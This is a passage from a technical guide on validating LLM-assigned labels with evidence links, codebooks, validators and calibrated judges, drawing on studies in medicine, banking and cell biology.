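| LLM against the majority of people, science and technology news | 0.84 | 0.43 |

People agreed far more on the new concepts, partly because some are defined by search patterns. Two computers running the same pattern always agree, so these concepts pass the test with a kappa of 1 by construction. On five concepts from the news task that require reading, the two LLMs had an average kappa of 0.75, while people averaged 0.39. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLMs trained on similar text share some blind spots. Checking agreement between LLMs is therefore a cheap way to discard bad definitions early, but the remaining definitions still need a test with people, preferably those who will use the labels.

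The stricter test did not reduce accuracy compared with the earlier method. Mean balanced accuracy over ten tasks was 0.708 with the new concepts and 0.707 with the old ones. A classifier that could use unnamed numerical features reached 0.790, about eight percentage points higher than with either set of readable concepts.

The average does not show how much scores varied between tasks. On sarcasm, the new concepts scored 0.575 and the earlier method 0.705, where guessing would score 0.5. On fake hotel reviews, the new concepts scored 0.600 and the unnamed features 0.870. Tone and style seem hard to capture in rules that different people can apply the same way. The new method also needed more concepts, with a median of 21.5 per task compared with about 6 for the earlier method, so an expert has more definitions to read. For 1,000 texts, it took 3 to 10 hours and cost $5 to $15, compared with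 $1 to $2 for the earlier method.

A fixed kappa threshold will remove some informative labels. If a label depends on expert judgement, a team could reasonably keep it and display its kappa next to it to show readers how much two experts would agree.

### Official codes from a restricted list

Medicine has an official list of diagnosis codes in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. An LLM that writes these codes from memory may invent one. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) describes a safeguard for labelling learned features inside models that predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. For each feature, an LLM reads the ten passages that activate it most strongly, writes a description and suggests five search terms. A search of the ICD-10-CM database with those terms returns candidate codes,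 and the LLM may choose only from these. Between 48% and 58% of the features received at least one code, depending on the set-up.

The safeguard ensures that a code exists in the database but not that it fits the feature, and several of the published examples fit badly. One learned feature appears in a summary table as "COPD exacerbation (J44.1)", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Its fuller description covers only worsening or new symptoms, and its sample passage mentions fever, pain and drainage. The feature's other code, G70.01, is for a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. The search probably matched on a word like "exacerbation". A doctor who saw only the summary table would reasonably think the model had detected lung disease.

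Other codes nearly contradict the descriptions of the features they label. ICD-10-CM mainly lists health problems, so it has few codes for normal findings. A learned feature for patients who walk unaided received R26.89 (abnormalities of gait) and M62.3 (immobility syndrome). Another, for a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, received R19.1 (abnormal bowel sounds). A third feature, also about walking independently, received no code, which was better than receiving a code for an abnormality.

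Mu and Chen acknowledge that no clinician checked these labels. They ran the labelling three times and measured agreement on two other questions, including whether each learned feature relates to mortality. For the mortality question, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was between 0.71 and 0.75. Because the same LLM did all three runs, this measures how consistent its answers are, not whether they are correct.

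An official code makes a weak inference look settled, because readers associate it with a diagnosis that somebody has made. Printing the code's full title next to the passage that led to it helps, because few doctors would accept the label "abnormal bowel sounds" beside a note that describes the abdomen as soft and normal.

### When nothing on the list fits

Every one of the 2,464 banking criteria received a valid label. This is weak evidence that the labels fit, because the prompt required the model to choose at least one label from the list and gave it no way to decline. Coverage would have been just as complete if half the criteria had fitted the list badly. The nine labels also came from an earlier version of the checklists. When the researchers applied them to the new version, the model had no way to report that a criterion needed a tenth label.

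Adding two options, abstention and "other", prevents most cases where the model has to choose a label that doesn't fit. Abstention means that the evidence doesn't justify any label, as when a customer's income is missing. "Other" means that the evidence is clear but the list has no label for it. It is better to keep them separate so that the team knows whether to collect more data or add a label to the list. Both options need a definition, or the model may use them for anything difficult. A team can test whether the model uses them correctly by including some items that it knows no label fits.

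A hierarchy of labels also lets annotators choose a broader term when they aren't sure of the exact one. For example, annotators who submit data to CELLxGENE can use "T cell" if they are unsure of the subtype. This label is less specific but still correct, and people searching for T cells will find the data.

Lists also go out of date. The Cell Ontology has gained over 1,000 cell types since 2019, and its editors have replaced the old label "pneumocyte" with "pulmonary alveolar epithelial cell". They now publish a new version about once a month, up from once or twice a year. Anyone can request a term by filling in a form with a name, a definition with a reference, and the part of the body where the cell occurs. Because each term has an identifier separate from its name, editors can rename it without breaking older records. Records should therefore include each label's identifier and the version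 of the list.

Most teams will not need monthly releases, but they do need to write down a revision rule before labelling starts. For example, a bank could review its "other" complaints every three months and add a label if 20 of them share a theme that no entry covers and two coders can agree on which complaints fit the new definition. It should then relabel the old complaints too. If the bank adds "voice-cloning scam" in June and applies it only to later complaints, this type of fraud will seem from its charts to have begun in June.

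## Making every label cite a feature

A codebook entry can list the evidence that a label requires, but the model can still return just the label, such as "thrifty". To prevent this, software can reject any label that comes without at least one evidence link, so the model has to try again or abstain.

A model that has to cite a feature for every label will usually find one, but that feature may not support the label well. The rule's usefulness depends on what counts as a link and what the software checks about each link.

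### Systems that come close

No published system appears to apply exactly this rule to short keyword tags, so a team has to assemble the design from related systems. The closest match is *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (Park, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It concerns human retinal cells that received weak radiation at one of five dose rates for nine weeks. Cell Painting is an imaging method that stains cells with fluorescent dyes so that software can measure their size, shape, brightness and texture. For each week and dose rate, an LLM had to suggest what was happening to the irradiated cells, using 11 permitted labels. These included "senescence_like", for cells that resemble aged cells that have stopped dividing, and "other_uncertain".

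The prompt listed the features that differed most from those of untreated cells, along with up to ten similar results from a public collection of cell experiments and up to ten snippets from papers. The measurements shared one identifier, and each retrieved item had its own. Park and colleagues instructed the model to reply only in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Each hypothesis had to contain a label, a summary, a confidence level, testable predictions and two lists of identifiers, one for measurements and one for retrieved items. Software accepted it only if

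Q ⊆ O, R ⊆ E, |Q| > 0 and |R| > 0

Here Q is the set of measurements that the hypothesis cites, and O is the set of measurements in the prompt. R is the set of retrieved items that the hypothesis cites, and E is the set of retrieved items in the prompt. In words, every cited identifier must exist in the prompt, and the hypothesis must cite at least one measurement and one retrieved item. If a hypothesis failed this check, the software prompted the model again, up to three times.

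All 136 hypotheses from the 45 prompts passed, but they had already come through the retry loop, so this result doesn't show how often the model cites correctly on the first attempt.

The larger weakness is that each prompt had only one measurement identifier for all its features. Hypotheses about larger cells and brighter cells from the same week would carry the same link, and the reader would have to work out which measurement was relevant to each. A label can cite a specific feature only if each feature has its own identifier.

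Other systems reward citations without requiring them. In *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (2026), an LLM scores tags such as "Payroll services", which replace the old categories and questionnaire answers on a marketplace for professionals. Two of the 15 points depend on whether the tag cites the category and answer it came from, so a tag with only a vague rationale can still score well. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that predicts product tags for shoppers. Its developers count a tag as a good training example only if the model explicitly referred to the shopper's profile and past behaviour when producing it. This should teach the model to use the data, but it doesn't by itself give a reader anything to look up.

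### The record

Here is a complete record for an invented tag, "ignores campaigns", on Cluster 3 of the shop data. Buchmüller and colleagues report that 4.6% of this cluster accepted a marketing campaign, compared with 17.6% of the other customers.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Cluster 3 | Identifies what the label describes |
| Label identifier | L07, list version 2 | Points to the codebook entry |
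| Feature identifier | Campaign response, mean | Names the column and the aggregate |
| Value | 4.6% | Gives the figure for the item |
| Reference value | 17.6%, all other customers | Gives "low" a fixed meaning |
| Direction | Lower | Records how the model read the comparison |
| Source location | Aggregates table of 1 October, row 212 | Lets an expert open the original |
| Abstention flag | No | Distinguishes "no label justified" from a failed answer |

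The feature identifier has to name both the column and the aggregate, because a cluster's mean spending and its share of low spenders are different figures from the same column. A label with several links repeats the fields from the feature identifier through the source location for each link. If the evidence is text, a quotation replaces the value, the source location gives the document and the position within it, and the reference value and direction stay empty.

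Some systems also record a judgement of the evidence. In *PlantMarkerBench* (2026), an LLM grades sentences from papers as evidence that a gene marks a particular type of plant cell. It records the type of evidence, the strength of support, a confidence level and a short rationale. The developers instructed it not to count a sentence as direct evidence merely because the gene and the cell type appear together. These fields can help a reviewer decide what to read first, but a program can't verify a judgement such as "strong support" by looking it up in a table, so it is better to store them apart from the fields that a program can check.

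### The validator

The validator is ordinary code that compares the record with the codebook and the stored data:

```
validate(record):
    if record.abstain:
        if record.label is empty: ACCEPT
        else: REJECT "both a label and an abstention"

    if record.label is not in the codebook: REJECT "label not permitted"
    if record.links is empty: REJECT "no evidence"

    for each link in record.links:
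        if link is a quotation:
            text = document at link.source
            if text does not exist: REJECT "no such document"
            if link.quote is empty: REJECT "empty quotation"
            if link.quote is not a substring of text: REJECT "not in the text"
        else:
            stored = aggregate for (record.item, link.feature)
            if stored does not exist: REJECT "no such feature"
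            if stored.value is MISSING: REJECT "no value recorded"
            if link.value or link.reference differs from stored: REJECT "wrong value"
            if link.direction is not the direction in stored: REJECT "misread"
            if the codebook expects another direction: REJECT "points the other way"

    ACCEPT
```

Checking that a feature exists is useful even when the model has the full list in its prompt. In *Auto-Features* (2026), an LLM that sorted a catalogue of car features into clusters also produced names that matched nothing in it. There were enough of these names to equal 7% of the catalogue's size.

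The direction of a feature's change needs two checks, because the model may misread the comparison, or may read it correctly but cite a change that counts against the label. In an example from Park and colleagues, the model labelled the cells from one week "senescence_like". A separate test compared the label with a table of relevant features, and seven of the eight features in the prompt counted as matches. One of the seven was texture contrast, which had fallen slightly, although the table lists it as rising in senescent cells. Four others had no expected direction, so they would have matched whichever way they moved. Only three features had an expected direction, and two of them moved that way.

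When the code checks whether a quotation appears in the source, it needs a separate check for empty quotations. These would otherwise pass, because software treats an empty string as part of every text. Real quotations can fail because a PDF has a line break in the middle of a sentence or uses curly quotation marks, so the code should standardise spaces and punctuation in both the quotation and the source before comparing them.

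An exact quotation can also come from the wrong passage. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. All of its answers would therefore pass a substring check, but the best model scored 53.6 out of 100 on F1, which measures how closely the words it picked matched those that researchers had highlighted. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these passages is partly subjective.

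When the validator rejects a record, it should return the specific error so that the model can correct it. But each retry also gives the model another chance to find a citation that passes, even if the cited feature is not the reason for the label. A team should therefore limit the retries, keep the rejected attempts, and review by hand any label that needed three tries.

### The glioblastoma ledger

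*Evidence-Bound Reasoning* describes a fuller version of these checks for patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. A classifier uses MRI scans to predict whether the MGMT gene carries methylation, a chemical change related to how the tumour responds to the drug temozolomide. Software computes 1,728 features per patient, 144 for each combination of four MRI sequences (different ways of taking the scan) and three tumour regions.

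For each of 331 patients, the researchers kept the five features that contributed most to the prediction and entered them in an evidence ledger. Each of the 1,655 entries has its own identifier.

| Part of the entry | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Patient, evidence identifier, MRI sequence, tumour region, feature identifier and exact feature name |
| Meaning | The property in plain terms, such as "enhancement heterogeneity", and its state: low, moderate, high or missing |
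| Origin | The raw value if there is one, the reference quartiles (Q25 and Q75) and the group of patients they came from |
| Link to the prediction | The predicted probability, and the size and direction of the feature's contribution |

Each entry includes the quartiles, so a reader can see why a value counts as "high". This matters because the 331 patients came from different hospitals than the 611 whose scans set the quartiles. When the researchers recalculated the quartiles from the new patients, 91.8% of patients kept the same state for the median feature describing tumour shape, but only 25.2% did for the median feature describing image intensity. Intensity features made up 21.6% of the ledger, so many entries could be correctly labelled "high" under the stored quartiles but have a different state under the recalculated ones. The ledger also stores this stability figure for each feature.

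In 45 entries (2.7%) the raw value was absent, for instance because the patient's tumour lacked one of the three regions. The ledger marks these features as "missing" because a zero would have looked like a very low measurement. Each entry still identifies the patient, region and feature, so the verifier can reject a claim that the feature was "low".

The verifier has a separate rule for each part of a claim. It checks that the evidence identifier exists and belongs to the right patient, then compares the MRI sequence, region, feature and state with the ledger. Further rules cover the predicted probability and the direction of the feature's contribution. If an entry records high enhancement heterogeneity in the enhancing part of the tumour, but a claim citing it reports low heterogeneity in the surrounding swelling, the verifier returns separate errors for the state and the region, which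 is more helpful than a single rejection.

The verifier also rejects claims that a feature caused the methylation or that the prediction confirms the methylation, but only if the structured claim carries a flag for causal language or for confirmation. When an LLM converts prose into structured claims, it sets those flags, so the verifier depends on the LLM's reading of the sentence to catch these two errors.

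The researchers tested the verifier on 6,620 structured claims. A quarter were correct, and the rest contained one, two or three deliberate errors of nine kinds. The verifier found every error and reported no false ones. This shows that the code works, but a perfect score was expected because each error altered a field that one of the rules compares with the ledger.

In a smaller test, GPT-5.6 Sol converted prose explanations into structured claims for the verifier to check. The researchers wrote 24 short explanations containing 72 claims, varying the wording for the scans and tumour regions. The model converted all 72 claims correctly, and the verifier then reached the expected verdict on all 24 explanations. The researchers call this a feasibility test because they wrote the explanations themselves and gave them a regular structure. A radiologist's free-form notes would be harder to convert.

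In another experiment, they replaced the classifier's predictions with simulated ones of decreasing quality. They measured quality by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random methylated case above a random unmethylated one. The verifier's accuracy stayed at 100% as the AUC fell from 0.899 to 0.500, which is chance level. The accuracy could hardly have changed, because none of the verifier's rules depends on whether the prediction is correct.

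The real classifier was barely better than chance on the 331 patients, with an AUC of 0.543, and it was wrong about 150 of them. Each of those 150 predictions still had five traceable pieces of evidence. For example, the classifier gave one patient with a methylated tumour a methylation probability of only 0.292, and the ledger shows which scan features contributed to that mistake. These links help with investigating errors, but a doctor could not have used their quality to tell which predictions to trust.

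### One citation or all that are needed

Requiring every label to cite at least one feature rules out labels that cite nothing, but many labels need more than one feature to support them. For example, "thrifty" depends on both spending and income, yet it would meet this requirement by citing spending alone.

A larger claim from Park and colleagues has the same problem. Their system combined the weekly results into a few general hypotheses. One was that cells at the three lowest dose rates adapt to the radiation, while cells at higher dose rates are enlarged and senescent. Nine weeks at the three lowest dose rates give 27 sets of measurements, and the system cited three of them for this hypothesis. It cited none from the higher dose rates, so it gave no measured evidence for half of the comparison.

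The validator can enforce the evidence required by each codebook entry, so that the label "thrifty" fails unless the record cites both spending and income. Asking the model for "all relevant evidence" is less reliable, because nobody can check that the list is complete, and the model may pad it with correlated features. It is more practical to enforce a fixed list and let the model add two or three other features.

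### Evidence before or after the label

It is probably better to have the LLM write the evidence before the label, because a label written first can influence which evidence the model picks. With the evidence first, the label can instead draw on what the model has already written. No published study appears to have compared the two orders for labels like these. Even with the evidence first, a model that reasons before it answers may choose a label before it writes either field.

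A more serious problem is that a model may produce a plausible label without using the data. Cho, Ka and colleagues (2024), in *DSAI*, gave GPT-4o examples of good advertising slogans and research-paper titles and asked what features they shared. They then repeated the test with bad examples described as good. Of the features GPT-4o listed for the bad slogans, 89.5% matched ones it had listed for the good slogans, and for titles the figure was 94.1%. With no examples, it still listed eight of the nine features that experts associate with good slogans. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may rely more on the data. But a model that lists brevity as a feature of good slogans from prior knowledge can easily find a short slogan to cite.

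Cho and colleagues propose a method that collects the evidence before wording any feature. An LLM describes each text from several angles, such as tone, without knowing that the goal is to find what makes a text good. It then groups similar descriptions, and the method calculates a score for each group:

score = 2 × (share of texts in the group that are good) − 1

If 90% of the texts with a playful tone are good, the score is 0.8 and "playful tone" becomes a feature of good texts. If only 20% are good, the score is −0.6 and the feature becomes "avoid a playful tone". Whether a trait is recommended or avoided depends on these counts, regardless of how the model itself would judge slogans. This method recovered all nine expert features for slogans and 10 of 12 for titles, but it listed 235 features for slogans and 198 for titles, and long lists make it easier to match the experts' features.

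A team labelling clusters could get some of the same protection by splitting the task into two calls. In the first call, the model picks the most distinctive features from the table without being given the permitted labels. In the second, it is given only those features and picks a permitted label or abstains. The label then can't depend on a column that the model didn't cite, although it can still depend on the model's assumptions about customers. The first call may also leave out a feature that matters for only one label, such as income for "thrifty", in which case the second call should end in an abstention.

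Evidence that comes after a label can still test the label fairly if it could prove the label wrong. *Objectively Evaluating the Reliability of Cell Type Annotation Using LLM-Based Strategies* (2024) describes LICT, a tool in which an LLM names the type of a group of cells and then lists 15 genes that such cells should express. The label passes if at least four of these genes are active in more than 60% of the cells. Otherwise, the tool shows the model which expected genes were present and which were absent, gives it ten more genes that distinguish the group, and asks it to revise the label. Asking for a revised label is better than asking for another citation, because the label itself may be wrong.

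### Who writes the number

The model can type "4.6%" itself, or it can cite the feature and let a program insert the figure. If the model types it, the validator needs a rule for rounding. Solatorio (2025) sets out several in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. In PCN, the model attaches an identifier to each number it writes, and a program compares the number with the stored one before displaying it. Depending on the rule, the number must match exactly, after rounding, or after conversion to other units (such as thousands), or it must fall within a set range if the text includes a word like "about". A number that fails or has no identifier appears without a verification mark. The program adds the mark, so the model can't fake it by typing a tick.

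The rounding rule can accept wrong figures because its formula rounds both the stored figure and the displayed one before comparing them. In Solatorio's example, the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. If the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, "6%" passes, but so does "6.4%". It is safer to round only the stored figure and require the displayed one to equal the result.

The model can't miscopy a figure if it writes only a reference to the feature and a program inserts the figure. SymGen, an earlier method that Solatorio discusses, places such references in the generated text to make checking by hand easier. But the figure will then be correct even if the model misinterprets it. For example, a model could wrongly write that Cluster 3 "responds well to campaigns", and the program would still insert the correct 4.6% next to it.

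The program should fill in the value, the reference value and the source location, while the model writes the label, the feature identifier and the direction. If the model writes "higher" for Cluster 3, the validator catches the mistake. Checking the values is still useful because, if someone recalculates the table, old records that no longer match it will fail and go back for review.

Solatorio warns that readers may take a verification mark on a number as a guarantee of the whole statement. A mark next to "ignores campaigns, 4.6%" should therefore read "figure matches table" rather than "verified", which would seem to cover the label "ignores campaigns" too.

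### Evidence against the label

Under the minimum rule, a model can cite the one feature that favours a label and leave out three that don't. LICT similarly passes a label with four active genes even if the other 11 are absent. It sends the absent genes back to the model only when the label fails, but an expert would want to see them when it passes too.

Each link needs a field for the finding's role so that experts can see contrary evidence. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) distinguishes findings that support a diagnosis, support a competing one, weaken or exclude the diagnosis, affect how likely the diagnosis was to begin with, or are probably irrelevant. The role depends on the diagnosis as well as the finding. For example, a skin problem is meaningful evidence for lupus but ambiguous for influenza, and a model that relied on it to diagnose a groin hernia would be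 suspect.

Each codebook entry can name the features that would count against its label, and the program can attach their values to every record with that label, whether or not the model mentions them. If the entry for "thrifty" names income, for example, every "thrifty" record would display income. This is better than requiring the model to cite at least one feature against every label. Some labels have no serious evidence against them, so the model would have to invent a weak objection. When there is a strong objection, the model could still cite a weak one, making its label more likely to pass.

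### Three tags that pass

The following tags are invented, but the figures come from the descriptions by Buchmüller and colleagues. In this example, the codebook permits all three tags and requires only the feature shown.

| Tag | Group | Cited feature | Value | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores campaigns | Cluster 3 | Share who accepted a campaign | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| Wine enthusiast | Cluster 0 | Average spending on wine | 471 | 227 |
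| Loyal | Cluster 0 | Average number of store purchases | 7.75 | 4.89 |

All three pass the validator, which checks that the labels are on the list, the columns exist, the figures match the table and the differences run in the stated direction. An expert who doubts a figure can look it up in seconds, but passing the validator does not show that the words on the left describe the customers.

The campaign figure shows that few households in Cluster 3 accepted an offer, but not that they ignored the offers. A household that reads every offer and declines it looks the same in the data as one that throws the offers away. If not accepting counted as ignoring, the tag would fit 95.4% of Cluster 3 and 82.4% of other customers. The cluster also spends less than the rest, so the offers may have been for things these households couldn't afford. "Low campaign acceptance" would be a safer label.

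The label "wine enthusiast" may reflect higher spending in general rather than a particular interest in wine. Cluster 0 spends about twice as much on wine as the other customers, but the same descriptions also call it a higher-spending group overall. The codebook entry should therefore require wine's share of total spending, which a program can compute from the table. It should also require a comparison with each of the other clusters, because an average over all other customers could hide a cluster that buys more wine than Cluster 0. Cluster 1 may well do so, since it has the highest total spending in the data.

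No column in the table can support the label "loyal". Loyalty means coming back to one shop when others are available, and the table covers only what households buy from a single company. The model describes Cluster 0 as parents with teenagers, who may shop often because they have more people to feed, and may shop just as often at a competitor. The figure of 7.75 purchases supports "frequent store buyer" at most. A label whose required evidence isn't in the data should be removed from the list for that dataset, because the at-least-one rule will otherwise push the model to cite whichever column looks most relevant.

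## Checking that the cited evidence supports the label

An exact quotation can pass the validator without justifying its label, just as the spending figure did for "wine enthusiast".

Requiring citations produces more of them. In *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, 19 of 20 AI-written answers contained citations when the prompt required them, compared with 5 of 20 when it didn't. The researchers did not check whether the cited papers existed or supported the answers.

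### Exact quotations and supported labels

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested whether quotations were real and whether they supported the label. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both, or neither. The models could also answer "unclear". In one condition the models gave only a label, and in the other they also had to copy a supporting quotation from the abstract. Each model labelled every abstract three times per condition, making 600 runs per model in each condition.

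Software checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the abstract. The same three models then judged whether each quotation supported its label, given only the label and the quotation.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, label only | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Coverage, label and quotation | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Macro-F1, label only | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.828 |
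| Macro-F1, label and quotation | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.777 |
| Exact quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Judged supported (range over three judges) | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |

Coverage is the share of runs that gave a usable label, not counting "unclear" or malformed answers. Macro-F1 measures accuracy on the runs with usable labels and weights all four labels equally, however rare they are.

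Requiring a quotation reduced coverage by 1.9 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 5.5 for Gemini and 1.5 for Claude. GPT-5.2 and Claude abstained more often, while Gemini's drop came mostly from malformed answers. Macro-F1 rose slightly for GPT-5.2 and Gemini but fell for Claude. When Windisch and colleagues took the majority answer from each set of three runs, Claude's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.5%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models showed no significant change.

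The last two rows of the table, for exact quotations and supported labels, both appear to be shares of all 600 runs, although Windisch and colleagues describe the supported labels as a share of predictions with evidence, which would make the rows hard to compare. GPT-5.2 gave a quotation in 506 runs, and no whole number out of 506 rounds to its 73.8% for supported labels, while 443 out of 600 does. If both rows are shares of all runs, 96% to 99% of the quotations were exact. If, in addition, no abstention counted as supported, the judges accepted between 51% and 93% of the labels that came with a quotation, depending on the model and the judge.

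Checking for exact quotations barely helped separate correct labels from incorrect ones. Claude's macro-F1 was 0.774 on runs with an exact quotation, about the same as before. On runs that a judge rated as supported, it was between 0.856 and 0.917. Support ratings therefore give some indication of whether a label is correct, but filtering by them means sending between a fifth and a half of all runs to a person.

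Gemini's labels were the most accurate, but its quotations were the least likely to support them. One likely reason is that it answered "unclear" in only 2.2% of runs, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.2. When an abstract doesn't state who could enrol, a model may infer the right answer from hints and then quote a sentence that doesn't establish it. Gemini's quotations also varied more between runs, with an average word overlap of 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the other two models, so an expert who reran the same abstract could easily get the same label with different evidence.

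No clinician checked the judges' ratings, and Windisch and colleagues treat them as an approximate signal.

### True labels with nothing to cite

In the cancer study, people consulted the full papers when deciding the correct labels, but the models did not receive those papers. Some correct labels may therefore have had no good supporting quotation in the abstract.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, found this problem on a large scale in hospital records. They examined 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission, with 242,729 recorded diagnoses, and used an LLM to compare each diagnosis with the information available at admission.

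| Category | Evidence at admission | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A specific finding, such as a scan report or laboratory result, directly substantiates the diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Partially supported | The evidence is only indirect, such as a related illness in the past or a medication taken at home | 37.0% |
| Unsupported | Nobody could derive the diagnosis from the admission data | 30.4% |

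Therefore, 30.4% of the diagnoses cannot be derived from the admission data. These diagnoses may well be correct, because the confirming evidence may have been a culture result that arrived later or a scan from another hospital. Only 16% of visits had any laboratory results time-stamped before admission.

These shares depend on an LLM's judgement. Four clinicians re-audited the categories, and Li and colleagues report that the same diagnostic systems ranked highest under a stricter standard confirmed by people. The ranking could stay the same even if a fair number of categories were wrong, so the percentages are less certain than the ranking.

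Requiring a citation for every label would push a model to cite something even for the 30.4%, so it is better to check first whether the input contains enough evidence for each label.

Even among the supported diagnoses, 43% appear word for word in the input. For example, a radiologist may already have written "pneumonia" in the scan report. Quoting the report is reasonable, but it passes on another expert's conclusion, and a reader who doubts that conclusion still has to look at the scan.

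### Five ways a valid citation can fail

A citation may be irrelevant because it concerns a different case. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a claim about the cancer drug olaparib as maintenance treatment after a first round of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. One passage reports that olaparib helped patients, but their cancer had come back, so they were at a different stage of the disease from those in the claim.

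Other evidence is relevant but too weak. *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital note that GPT-5 accepted as evidence of an old myocardial infarction (a past heart attack). GPT-5 cited the words "myocardial infarction", but according to the full sentence, an infarction is less likely than another heart condition and only "cannot be excluded".

Ambiguous evidence fits several labels about equally well. Another note in *MedicalBench* lists furosemide, which removes excess fluid. Doctors prescribe it for both kidney failure and heart failure, so the prescription alone doesn't show which one a patient has. The note also lists calcium acetate, which dialysis patients take to control phosphate, and valganciclovir, an antiviral often given after a kidney transplant. Medical experts inferred kidney failure from the three drugs together, but GPT-5 rejected the label because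 the note never mentioned kidney failure, so a model can be too strict as well as too lenient.

A citation can also be sound but contradicted by evidence that the model left out. Krishna and colleagues include a trial in which vitamin D with calcium reduced falls among older adults, and another in which a large annual dose of vitamin D increased them. The label "prevents falls" would look well supported if the model cited only the first trial. Sometimes the contrary evidence is not in the input, and a judge who reads only the abstract cannot catch an error that is apparent only from the full paper. In the cancer study, one annotator had labelled seven trials "metastatic", mostly from their abstracts, until the full papers showed that the trials also admitted patients with localised disease.

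Finally, the evidence may be true of nearly every item, whatever its label. For example, a bank's model might tag a complaint "fraud" and quote "I want my money back". The quote is accurate, but the same words also appear in complaints about fees, failed transfers and broken cash machines.

The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates right labels from wrong ones:

likelihood ratio = share of items with the evidence when the label is right / share with the evidence when it is wrong

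For example, suppose that 10% of the patients on a ward have sepsis, and that fever occurs in 80% of them and in 40% of the other patients. The likelihood ratio for fever is then 2. Before anyone takes a patient's temperature, the odds of sepsis are 1 to 9. A fever doubles them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. A record could therefore correctly cite "temperature 38.6" for the label "sepsis", and the label would still probably be wrong.

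The ratio for "I want my money back" would be close to 1, so the quotation should barely change anyone's mind. The ratio for ambiguous evidence depends on the comparison. Furosemide has a high ratio for kidney failure when patients with kidney failure are compared with healthy people, but a much lower one when they are compared with heart patients. The comparison should therefore include the alternative labels that an expert would seriously consider.

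### Asking experts

Experts can judge support by reading the evidence alongside several candidate labels and choosing which, if any, it justifies. They should not know which label the model chose, because knowing it could influence their reading. The sample should also include evidence the model cited for wrong labels, because otherwise an expert who accepted everything would get a perfect score.

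Experts also need specific questions. In *EviDx*, Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an LLM copy the key evidence for each diagnosis from medical cases. Physicians reviewed a subset, assessing whether each passage was in the original case, was clinically relevant to the diagnosis, and helped to distinguish that diagnosis from plausible alternatives. A program can answer the first question. The third is the most useful for finding ambiguous evidence, because a passage can be clinically relevant to several diagnoses.

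This review is weaker than a blind test of support because the LLM had the correct diagnosis when it selected the passages, and the physicians judged how relevant they were to that diagnosis. It can't show whether physicians would have noticed poor evidence for a wrong diagnosis. Zeng and colleagues call it a plausibility check and suggest larger, blinded annotation as a next step.

Zeng and colleagues also used the passages to check whether AI systems mentioned the right evidence in their reasoning. With the whole case in its prompt, the small model Llama 3.1 8B mentioned 63.8% of the reference evidence for one dataset. When it had to request information step by step, it mentioned only 15.1%, yet its accuracy on multiple-choice diagnosis rose from 17% to 31%. They suggest that a model given the whole case often copies passages from it, which raises the share of evidence mentioned without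 showing that the model uses the evidence better. Matching a model's text against a list of reference evidence is therefore a poor way to judge whether the evidence supports the label.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

Experts rarely have time to read thousands of labels, so a team may want an LLM to judge most of them. It can first have experts rate a random sample blind, then run the judge on the same sample. Two figures matter: the share of supported labels that the judge accepts (a) and the share of unsupported labels that it accepts (b). If the judge accepts a share p of the full dataset, the estimated share that is really supported is

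s = (p − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of all labels. In the sample, it accepted 90% of the labels that experts considered supported and 30% of the others. The estimated share of supported labels is then (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.67, or about two-thirds. This is close to 70% only because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The judge accepts 30% of the unsupported third, which is 10% of all labels, so one in seven of the labels it accepts is unsupported.

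The sample must contain enough unsupported labels to estimate b, and a team should repeat the calibration whenever it changes the model or the prompt. *MedicalBench* shows how much the prompt can matter. Its task is similar to a judge's: the model must decide whether a hospital note supports a diagnosis. GPT-5 recognised 50% of the supported diagnoses when the prompt included an instruction to consider implied evidence, and 24% when it did not.

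More recent models have not solved this task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had the best F1 scores in *MedicalBench*, at 0.62. Yang and colleagues made the benchmark hard by selecting supported diagnoses that two earlier models had rejected, so the scores don't measure how often a judge errs on ordinary notes. But they suggest that implied evidence should get extra weight in the calibration sample.

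Experts are still needed even when several models judge the labels. In the cancer study, Gemini accepted 59.0% of its own labels, while GPT-5.2 accepted 48.0% of them. Gemini was also the most lenient judge of the other two models' labels. Without expert ratings, nobody can tell whether Gemini was too lenient or the others were too strict.

Ordinary code can catch some errors that an LLM judge misses. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a verifier that uses both. Code looks for gene and pathway identifiers that appear in a statement but not in its evidence, while an LLM rates how well the evidence supports the statement. A statement loses its "supported" rating if either check fails. This suits work where a false label does more harm than an extra review.

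### Testing cell-type labels against the data

Some labels predict something that a program can test. If a cluster consists of T cells, genes typical of T cells should be active in it. LICT tests labels this way, requiring at least four of 15 expected genes to be active in the cluster.

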